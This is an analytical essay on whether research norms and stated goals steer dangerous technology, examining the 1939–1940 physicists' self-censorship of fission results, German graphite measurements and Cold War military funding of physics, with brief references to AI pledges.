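# Do research norms and stated goals steer AI development? Evidence from nuclear physics, biotechnology, cryptography and AI itself

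## How a stated goal could steer research, and how to tell

Scientists and companies whose work could do great harm often declare what the work is for and what they will not do. Physicists, molecular biologists, cryptographers and AI developers have all done this in open letters, conference statements, company charters and codes of conduct. Some people think such declarations can control technology, with a lighter touch than law and more quickly. Others think they describe what the signers meant to do anyway, or serve as advertising. The two sides disagree about whether the declarations led anyone to build, publish or abandon anything.

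Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether stated goals steer research. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and admitted that this might mean abandoning worthwhile work. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that the colleagues complied, as far as anyone can know. Google promised in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons, but dropped the promise from its published principles in February 2025.

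Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a method for making a virus spread more easily might help both vaccine designers and a weapons programme. A research norm is a shared expectation about how to do research and what to publish or withhold, maintained mainly by peers and without the force of law. A stated goal is a purpose that a researcher, laboratory, funder or company publicly gives for its work. A gatekeeper is a body that can withhold something researchers need, such as a journal, a funder, an employer or a supplier. A norm or goal steers research when the research would have gone differently without it.

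Many research norms are unwritten, but a profession, institution or company can adopt a written set, called a code of conduct. In the European Research Council's *Who writes the rules of science?*, the historians Vandendriessche and Cabanel describe European scholars of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries who learned rules of trust and honour by taking part. Written codes multiplied in the twentieth century, after medical scandals and as international collaboration came to need common standards. Vandendriessche and Cabanel think the codes helped to change science by making expectations explicit, though there was much of scientific life that the codes did not cover.

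### From words to research

Stated goals and norms can influence research in several ways, which differ mainly in who must accept them. The most direct is by changing which problems researchers choose. A biologist who accepts that a class of experiment is off limits does not design such experiments, apply for money to do them or train students in the methods. Over the years, this effect can grow without enforcement.

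A stated goal also affects who joins an organization. People who care about the goal apply for jobs and people who dislike it go elsewhere, and staff who joined because of it may later hold management to it. Sundaram puts a lot of weight on who the scientists are, how they trained and what responsibility they feel. She defines governance as how people shape and steer technologies, and treats regulation as only one part of it.

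Peer pressure can work even on researchers who do not share the norm, because disapproving colleagues can withhold invitations, collaboration and jobs. But those colleagues have to be able to see what the researchers are doing. The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, thought fraud was rare because fellow experts could check the results. He doubted that scientists were unusually honest, and he expected abuses wherever that check failed. Researchers at a weapons laboratory, or at a company that keeps its results to itself, escape much of this pressure.

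Gatekeepers can steer research without persuading researchers. If a funder will not pay for an experiment, the applicant's opinion of the rule hardly matters. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* suggests that funders' influence is strong, because a small majority of the researchers it surveyed said that researchers should change their interests to get funding. That finding is about opinions rather than conduct, and money can also draw people into a dangerous subject. Journals and conferences have a similar influence, since scientists win recognition by publishing. From 2020 the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading venue for AI research, required authors to submit a statement on the ethics and likely social consequences of their work. The rule could make authors write the statement without changing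 what research they chose to do.

Finally, governments can turn a norm into law. The guidelines that biologists agreed in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, became the basis for much regulation of recombinant DNA in the United States and elsewhere, as Sundaram recounts. Once a norm is law, it no longer depends on goodwill, and it binds newcomers who took no part in the original discussion. However, its own effect becomes harder to separate from the effect of the law.

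### What else the words might be doing

A stated goal could steer research in any of these ways, but that does not mean it did in a given case. A statement may describe what its signers already wanted. Laboratories with no interest in a risky experiment lose nothing by giving it up, and they are probably the most likely to sign. Signers will then behave differently from non-signers even if the pledge has no effect.

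A statement may also win money or trust. *A Sociology of Expectations* describes how ventures in fields such as clinical biotechnology depend on promises to keep investment coming before anyone has shown a practical use. A promise about safety could similarly attract customers and recruits and make regulators more patient, whether or not the company behaved any differently.

Or the signers may hope to ward off regulation. Sundaram raises this possibility about Asilomar, where some 150 molecular biologists met with a handful of lawyers and a single bioethicist, and left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. If that was the motive, there might have been a stricter law without the norm, and a norm that everyone followed could have left research freer than it would otherwise have been.

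A goal stated for any of these motives can still have an effect. A company may publish a promise because it wants to please its customers, and then find that its own employees expect it to keep the promise.

### Three questions for any case

To tell these readings apart, one can ask three things of any norm or stated goal:

1. Would the actors have done the same without it?
2. Did it hold when it became costly?
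3. Did others do the work instead?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the norm, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from grant applications and drafts written before the norm, private letters, the conduct of similar groups that never adopted it, and what people did once it lapsed.

Keeping a promise is stronger evidence for a norm when people have a reason to break it, because a promise that is easy to keep is consistent with every explanation. If people still keep it when a rival is gaining ground or a war has started, something is holding them back from what they would otherwise do. That may be a law or the fear of a lawsuit, so a promise kept under pressure strengthens the case for the norm without settling it. A norm that collapses under pressure may still have had an effect before then.

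Displacement occurs when one group does the work that another has given up. Finding it requires looking beyond the people who made the promise to other countries, other companies and secret programmes, where the evidence is usually thinnest.

Compliance with a pledge doesn't by itself show how much the pledge changed research. In an invented example, twelve laboratories can run a hazardous experiment, and ten sign a pledge not to run it for five years. The other two refuse and run it three times each whatever the signers do, which makes six experiments. The pledge's effect depends on how many experiments the signers would have run without it and on how many more, if any, the two refusers run in response.

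| What the signers would have done | What happens under the pledge | Compliance | Experiments without pledge | Experiments with pledge | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None would have run it | Nothing changes | 100% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Four would have run it once each | The funder moves all four grants to the refusers | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Four would have run it once each | The refusers have room for only one more | 100% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
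| All ten would have run it once each | Three break the pledge, and nobody replaces the other seven | 70% | 16 | 9 | 7 |

The effect of the pledge is the number of experiments that signers gave up because of it, minus the number that others ran in their place. When the funder moves all four grants, the effect is 4 − 4 = 0, even though four laboratories gave up experiments and all ten kept the pledge. The compliance rate is not part of this calculation, and in this example the pledge that three laboratories broke prevented the most experiments.

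Counting experiments leaves out timing. Suppose the refusers needed three years to prepare for the four extra experiments. The five-year total would still be ten, but some results would arrive later. That delay could matter a great deal if somebody used the three years to develop a vaccine.

### Norms and counter-norms

How plausible an effect seems at the outset depends on one's general view of science and technology. Merton took norms seriously as causes. He defined the ethos of science as the values and norms that scientists feel bound by. Scientists learn these by precept and example, face sanctions for breaking them, and to varying degrees absorb them into conscience. The first of the four norms he named, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", meaning common ownership, assigns findings to the community and leaves the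 discoverer only recognition. Disinterestedness comes from institutional controls that make it in scientists' interest to serve knowledge, whatever their private motives. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement and examining every belief, including sacred ones, by evidence and logic.

In dual-use research, a physicist who asks colleagues to withhold a dangerous result is asking them to go against common ownership, one of their profession's central norms. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm. His example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher whom Aldous Huxley thought selfish for leaving important discoveries unpublished. According to Merton, scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive.

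Ian Mitroff of the University of Pittsburgh interviewed more than 40 scientists from the Apollo lunar missions, four times each over about three years, to see whether they resembled Merton's picture of scientists. Virtually all of them laughed at the notion of the dispassionate observer, Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, and one said that a disinterested scientist, if such a person existed, probably would not be worth much. Mitroff (1974), in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists*, therefore proposed that each norm has an opposite which scientists also honour. PSU Psychology's *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduces his list, which sets particularism against universalism, interestedness against disinterestedness and organised dogmatism against organised scepticism. It also sets "solitariness"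 against common ownership, meaning that scientists keep protective control over their discoveries and secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act". Mitroff argued that science seems to need the conflict between norms and counter-norms in order to be rational at all. Several of his interviewees said that without committed advocates one side of an argument would never get a hearing.

These were prestigious scientists in a single field, and their attachment to their theories about the moon is only loosely relevant to whether they would withhold a dangerous result. Still, if scientists can appeal to one norm for publishing and another for withholding, an outsider cannot predict what they will do from the norms alone.

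Merton's defenders can reply that norms were never meant to predict behaviour. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who distinguishes the standards by which people judge behaviour from the behaviour itself. Merton had argued similarly about the First World War, when German, French and English scientists disparaged one another's work on national grounds. He held that the breach confirmed the norm, because such bias is shameful only by the standard of universalism. That may be right as an account of what a norm is, but a norm steers research only if the standard, or the fear of condemnation, changes what somebody does. *Science's Norms vs. Ideology Analysis* summarises a harsher view from the sociologist Michael Mulkay, that the supposed norms are better understood as an ideology, an idealised picture of science that scientists adopted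 although their practice often departs from it.

### Momentum or choice

Technological determinists doubt that norms could achieve much even if every scientist held them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its components exist, as the steamboat did once there were boats and steam engines. Their main evidence was that several people often make the same invention independently.

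Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply the argument to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in the same year, 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues even quote Merton, who considered independent multiple discovery the normal pattern in science. Restraint, they say, can only delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because it had cheap substitutes, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries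 built them. Human cloning looks to them like a genuine exception, but its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. (The essay closes with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs at the company, so it is itself a stated goal put to work in recruitment.)

The opposing school holds that society shapes technology. In *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) concede that determinism is partly true, since technology affects how people live together, but they reject the idea that technology changes of its own accord. They point out that inventions that seem identical often differ in important ways, and that although new technology grows out of old technology, engineers can always use the old technology in more than one way. They also worry that people who believe in determinism think about how to adapt to technology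 and stop thinking about how to shape it. Drago makes a similar argument in reply to Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*, saying that developers can still advance some technologies ahead of others.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the claims are specific. Over a century, competition between firms and between states may well lead the world to develop most technologies that confer a large advantage, but over ten years in one field, people may still decide which version to build, when, and with what safeguards. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation are possible, so a norm that held back a dangerous technology for fifteen years would be consistent with their thesis and still count as steering. Their answer on cloning also limits the thesis to technologies with quick, large benefits, which excludes a good deal of research.

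### When promises become requirements

Another group of sociologists studies expectations, starting from the statements themselves. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that promises turn into requirements. Roughly, a researcher or firm promises a capability that is still vague. A funder provides money because of the promise, and the grant specifies what the project must deliver. Rivals hear of it and start their own projects for fear of being left behind. Eventually, everyone in the field feels obliged to pursue what began as an option. Van Lente's cases include the worldwide race for high-definition television. Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise describe promises as devices that make a new technology appear necessary and align many actors' expectations. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022), a lecture covering AI among other fields,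 treats promises as part of research and innovation, not merely an aid to them.

On this account, a stated goal can steer research even if it is insincere. The account also suggests another explanation for the momentum that determinists observe, which is that a technology may look inevitable partly because so many people have already promised it to one another.

It is less clear that the mechanism works for restraint. The theory grew out of promises to build something, which make funders expect a product and give rivals a reason to hurry. A promise not to build something has neither effect, so it probably becomes a requirement only when someone with leverage over whoever made it, such as a funder, a regulator or the staff, wants it kept and can find out whether it was.

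## Physicists and the secrecy of nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In 1939 and 1940 a small group of physicists, most of them refugees from fascism, tried to persuade their profession to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. The first attempt failed within weeks. The second produced a working system of censorship that no law required, in the United States, about a year and a half before the country went to war. Historians still disagree about whether it slowed the German research that the physicists feared.

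### Two numbers worth hiding

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two, which releases energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this in Germany in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it. Nobody yet knew whether the split also released new neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Some neutrons escape from the uranium, and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. A chain reaction therefore continues only if k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, is at least 1. If k is 1.1, a single fission leads to about 14,000 fissions a hundred generations later, while at 0.9 the reaction dies out. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, which leaves little room for losses.

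Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its nuclei and absorbs very few of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, works well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, but in 1939 nobody knew how strongly carbon absorbed neutrons. In 1939 the physicists tried to hide how many neutrons each fission releases, and in 1940 they tried to hide how strongly carbon absorbs them.

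### Szilard's plan

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought, correctly, that the chain reactions he then had in mind were unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and found secrecy alien to science. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), conducted by the researcher Katja Grace, the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks Szilard wanted the patent to interest the British authorities and never expected it to stop the Germans.

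Szilard, by then living in New York, heard about fission in January 1939. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls asking Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to talk to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, about the need for secrecy. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

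On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable him a proposal to hold back publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He remarked that probably every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

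The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and put the number at about two. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to reconsider. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the wish of the majority and arranged for the journal to delay printing. When he heard of the French note, he wanted to publish after all. Szilard argued that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, because they would know his results without his knowing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

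While Pegram thought it over, the Austrian émigré Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled a specific plan to Paris on 31 March. Authors would keep sending papers to journals, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript. Authors would set aside Merton's norm of common ownership but still get credit for their work, because the journals could certify who had been first.

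The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised their support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb or that anyone could keep it secret, but he cooperated and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed. The organizers recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

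### Joliot's refusal

The French discussed the plan at length and turned it down. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, so far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. If rivals published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they considered a much closer prospect than a bomb. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

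A mistake in an American press release probably hardened their view. It presented the French discovery as a confirmation of earlier work at the Carnegie Institution, but the Carnegie physicists had seen only the occasional neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. It looked to the French as though the secret was out and someone else had the credit. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot answered that he would publish. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also attributes his decision to an American publication, a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

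Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, this decision was based on a false premise. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were already circulating. But it was Szilard who had told Goldhaber, and Goldhaber had promised to keep the results secret.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. According to Weart, the paper prompted official research in Britain, where George Thomson alerted the government, and in Germany, where Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. He thinks it may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

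The timing weakens the German half of this claim. Joos wrote on 22 April itself, after his assistant Wilhelm Hanle had given a talk on a possible uranium reactor, so the French note of March probably influenced him more than the April figure did. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery during 1939, describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge. If Joliot had agreed in April, the pact would have hidden one important number from people who already understood its significance.

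### The second attempt

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain began to withhold work on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. Szilard hoped that Washington's new advisory committee on uranium would impose secrecy. He suggested to its chairman, Lyman Briggs, that young physicists who withheld papers should receive extra salary, since they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves if they felt the need.

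Szilard was already doing this, one paper at a time. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print them yet. This was partly a bargaining move, because he planned to publish unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

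Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had ruled for publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself fission. The paper described what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard's reply implied that there was an official scheme for withholding papers, though none existed, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

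On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Nobody had approached them in time about withholding their work, and they had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just found a way to make secrecy routine. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he had got it to set up a committee on publications, and he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee circulated each paper by mail and told the editor whether to publish it. Breit promised authors that withheld papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public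 spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to him while German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army. Lawrence said that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

Weart judges that the censorship was total within weeks, and the Smyth Report congratulates American scientists on their complete cooperation. Physicists ran the scheme with almost no government participation. Weart says there was none, but Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, sat on Breit's subcommittee. Still, no official could compel an author or an editor to comply. The number of papers to review soon fell to almost zero as physicists moved into war work.

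### Did it slow Germany down?

Weart's argument that secrecy had an effect rests mainly on carbon. German scientists measured how strongly it absorbs neutrons, got too high a value and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that if they had read Fermi's figure in 1940, they might have stayed with graphite, and the war might conceivably have gone differently.

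Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Physicists express absorption as an area, in millibarns (thousandths of a barn), and a larger area means that a nucleus captures neutrons more readily. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen let neutrons spread through a sphere of Siemens graphite bricks and measured the characteristic distance L that they travelled. They then calculated the absorption as

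σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. The result was 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, attributed 1.7 to impurities in the ash and were left with 7.5 for carbon itself. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work with more than 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable.

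He had made two errors. His value for σₛ, which Fermi also used, was about a fifth too low and pushed the absorption up. He also missed the boron in the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, but much of it escapes when graphite burns, so it did not show up in the ash. Fermi ran into the same puzzle with American graphite that very month. Park and colleagues recalculated the figures for both countries:

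| Material | Wartime value (millibarns) | Corrected value (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Graphite made for the first reactor (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 4.9 (Fermi, 1942) | 3.2 | none |

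So Bothe was roughly right about the graphite he had, although he was wrong about carbon itself. Even after correction, that graphite falls only just inside the limit, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large.

The value Fermi withheld in 1940 was 3.0 millibarns. It came from a flawed experiment and was close to the modern figure largely by luck. It also exactly matched Werner Heisenberg's 1939 prediction for carbon, so publication might well have led Bothe to look for impurities. But the Germans found them anyway. Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, and the Army acknowledged it in its February 1942 review but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

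For Germany that was probably true. American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, and Siemens had used imported American coke until deliveries stopped in January 1940. Coke of any kind was very scarce in Germany because the steel industry needed it. Even the Americans did not solve the problem until 1942, when they found an unusually pure coke at a Pennsylvania oil company. A test pile reached a k of 0.995 that May. They then raised furnace temperatures to about 3,000°C, gave graphite the highest priority in war production and started the first reactor on 2 December. One piece of testimony conflicts with the view of Park and colleagues. A Siemens manager said in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the first American reactor used more than 350 tonnes.

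Other historians doubt that graphite was decisive. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, point out that Germany had captured the world's only large heavy-water plant, in Norway, and did not pay for what it took from occupied countries. Heavy water also allows a compact reactor, which suited a navy interested in submarine propulsion. (They date the Army's choice of heavy water to May 1940 but also attribute it to Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later.) More importantly, they argue that Germany never began a bomb project. Nobody there worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did so in Britain in a memorandum of March 1940. Szilard's campaign played no part in keeping that memorandum secret, but its secrecy may have mattered more than anything he persuaded people to withhold.

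The publication of the Berkeley paper was close to a test of what a leak could do. German physicists read it in 1940 and could infer from it, together with published theory, that a reactor would produce a new bomb material. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg's, used it to correct his own idea for such a material. Yet the Army's 1942 review, which drew on some 140 secret reports, shows that nobody had followed the paper up. Since it had so little effect, Turner's paper is unlikely to have transformed the programme, though it would have spelled out what the Germans had to infer.

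Grace studied the question for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems about right. The best remaining argument for a larger effect concerns money and attention. In the United States, the carbon result helped those asking for government support in May 1940, and it might have done the same in Germany if it had been published. Popp and colleagues think that a German plutonium bomb had a slim chance, and only if a determined project had started by about the middle of that year.

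### What the silence told the Soviet Union

Withholding papers also had a drawback that its organisers apparently did not foresee. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the army, searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to a short Linda Hall Library biography. He inferred that those countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* tells a similar story about Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later directed the Soviet project, and his colleagues, but it gives no date and is weaker evidence than Flerov's letter.

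The missing papers were one influence among several on the Soviet programme. Published papers had already prompted Maslov to urge military use of atomic energy, and his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) cites recent research, most of it foreign. *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) gives the main role to spies, who reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the editors of a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria credit both Soviet scientists and Soviet intelligence. The missing papers probably made the spies' reports easier to believe, but they are unlikely to have created the programme.

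Publishing could also reveal information about a country's nuclear work. German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the physicists whom any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals in the early war years and concluded that Germany had no crash programme.

### What the campaign changed

Without the campaign, the physicists would clearly have published several of these papers. Anderson's thesis was in proof, Turner had a finished paper, and Fermi thought the request absurd. Official secrecy would have come eventually, as it did in every country at war, so the campaign probably brought American secrecy forward by between several months and a year and a half. Wellerstein gives more weight to what grew out of the campaign. Breit's review of papers gradually developed into secrecy run by the civilian government and then by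 the Army.

The norm of withholding results failed the first time it required a sacrifice. In April 1939 a laboratory that kept quiet risked losing priority and funding to one that published, and the French would not take that risk. A year later American physicists held back papers that could have made their names. The plan and many of the people were the same or similar, but France was falling, the editors were acting together, and Breit had offered authors deferred credit. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, although Lawrence's letter suggests that the war did most to change minds.

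While the agreement had gaps, other scientists published some of the work being withheld. Joliot's team published what the Columbia group was holding back, and a Berkeley team published the first half of Turner's idea. After June 1940 there was little chance of this, because scientists in the other leading countries had mostly stopped publishing too.

The secrecy did not restrain the research. The physicists withheld results from Germany while pressing their own government to move faster, and Szilard pressed hardest.

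### Where the physicists' influence ended

In 1940 the physicists still controlled their own results, and friendly editors ran the journals. The physicists lost that control in June 1942, when the government began to centralise the work in the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, forbade scientists to discuss anything beyond their own tasks. Szilard had spent years asking for secrecy, but he objected strongly to this restriction. Groves drafted a letter recommending Szilard's internment and kept him under surveillance throughout the war, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

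On 11 June 1945 Szilard and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a report named after their committee's chairman, James Franck. It argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could then stop it. In July Szilard circulated a petition to President Truman with a similar warning. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration. The scientists could no longer withhold anything the government needed. Szilard's position had also shifted. In January 1944 he had urged faster work on the bomb because he believed the public would not accept the sacrifices that peace required until someone had used it.

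After the war many of the scientists organised, and the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy with some initial success. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and made whole categories of nuclear ideas secret from the moment anyone thought of them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities then pursued members of the federation and leaked selected allegations of communist sympathies. By that time the armed forces were also paying for much of American physics. Wellerstein says that the people who set up the first self-censorship had expected it to be temporary, and that even the military planners had expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

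## Research purposes written for military funders

By the early 1950s, the American armed forces and the agency that made nuclear weapons were paying for nearly all basic physics research in the country's universities. Researchers who take such money often have to say how their work will serve defence. This written purpose may direct the research, or it may be a formality added to work they had already chosen. In a secret programme, the public purpose may also be a cover for the real one. American physics, Soviet biology and American AI all relied on military money during the Cold War, and the written purpose had a different effect in each.

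### Did military money distort physics?

The historian Paul Forman measured the growth and funding of American physics in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), and Kaiser (2020) went through the figures in a lecture at MIT. Funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of it in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, although Congress had set up the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Those percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex, as defence-related. Because the commission also paid for most of the big particle accelerators, the percentages overstate how much of this physics had any bearing on weapons.

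Forman argued that military funding turned physics towards techniques useful for weapons while physicists went on believing that they chose freely. They knew who was paying. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a great part of American physics had been tied to national security for fifteen years. If Forman was right, physicists did not see how the funding affected their choices. This can happen without an officer giving orders, because students train on the equipment that the funding has bought, and the next interesting problem is often one that the equipment can solve.

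The historian Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that this was what physics had become, and that there was no truer physics for the money to have diverted anyone from. *Cold war and hot physics* describes a field that flourished and diversified under military patronage. Particle physics grew, and so did branches directly relevant to national security, such as microelectronics.

Both historians think that military patronage changed what physicists worked on. They disagree about whether to call the change a distortion. That depends on what physics ought to have been, which archival evidence cannot settle. Evidence can show how far the funder's purposes determined particular pieces of research. Useful evidence would include what researchers hoped to do before they found a funder, whether they could turn down the funder's requests, what people with other money did on the same problem, and what happened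 when the military money stopped.

### The maser and the laser

Forman took his main example from quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. A maser amplifies microwaves by making energised molecules or atoms give up their energy in step with a passing wave. A laser does the same with light.

In *Charles Townes*, Aaserud (1987) interviewed the physicist who led the work on the first maser. Townes spent the war designing radar bombing systems at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He warned that water vapour would absorb the short wavelength planned for a new radar. The services built the radar anyway, and it proved nearly useless in the humid Pacific. Townes then made the absorption of microwaves by molecules his field of research, and he and others started quickly because they could use surplus radar parts.

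In 1948 Townes moved to a laboratory at Columbia University that the three armed services funded jointly. Its official purpose was to develop magnetrons, the tubes that generate radar waves. The sponsors occasionally suggested that he work on magnetrons, but he told them he was not interested, and they did not insist. The Navy later had him chair a committee on generating millimetre waves, which are shorter than most radar waves. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that he wanted such waves for his own research, because they would let him study more kinds of molecule. He thought of the maser while in Washington for a committee meeting, as he considered why all the other approaches had failed. By his account, the Navy paid little attention to the maser until it worked, in 1954.

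Townes's commercial employer, Bell Laboratories, gave him less freedom. It let him continue his research but would not hire a second physicist for the subject, because it saw no use for the work in communications. General Electric told a friend of his in the same field to measure the electrical properties of solids instead.

Townes chose his work at the Columbia laboratory freely, without the laboratory's purpose dictating it, but the war had done much to create his options. His problem, skills and equipment came from radar, and he was thinking about short waves because of the Navy's committee when the idea came. Forman could accept every detail of this account.

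Physicists' private papers provide a more direct test. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the claim that military money drew attention away from fundamental problems and towards devices. It finds that scientists in quantum electronics who worked on military devices pursued fundamental questions at the same time. In its main example, Marlan Scully's applied and basic research each contributed to the other. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, but the study cannot show what other fields lost when people and money went into quantum electronics.

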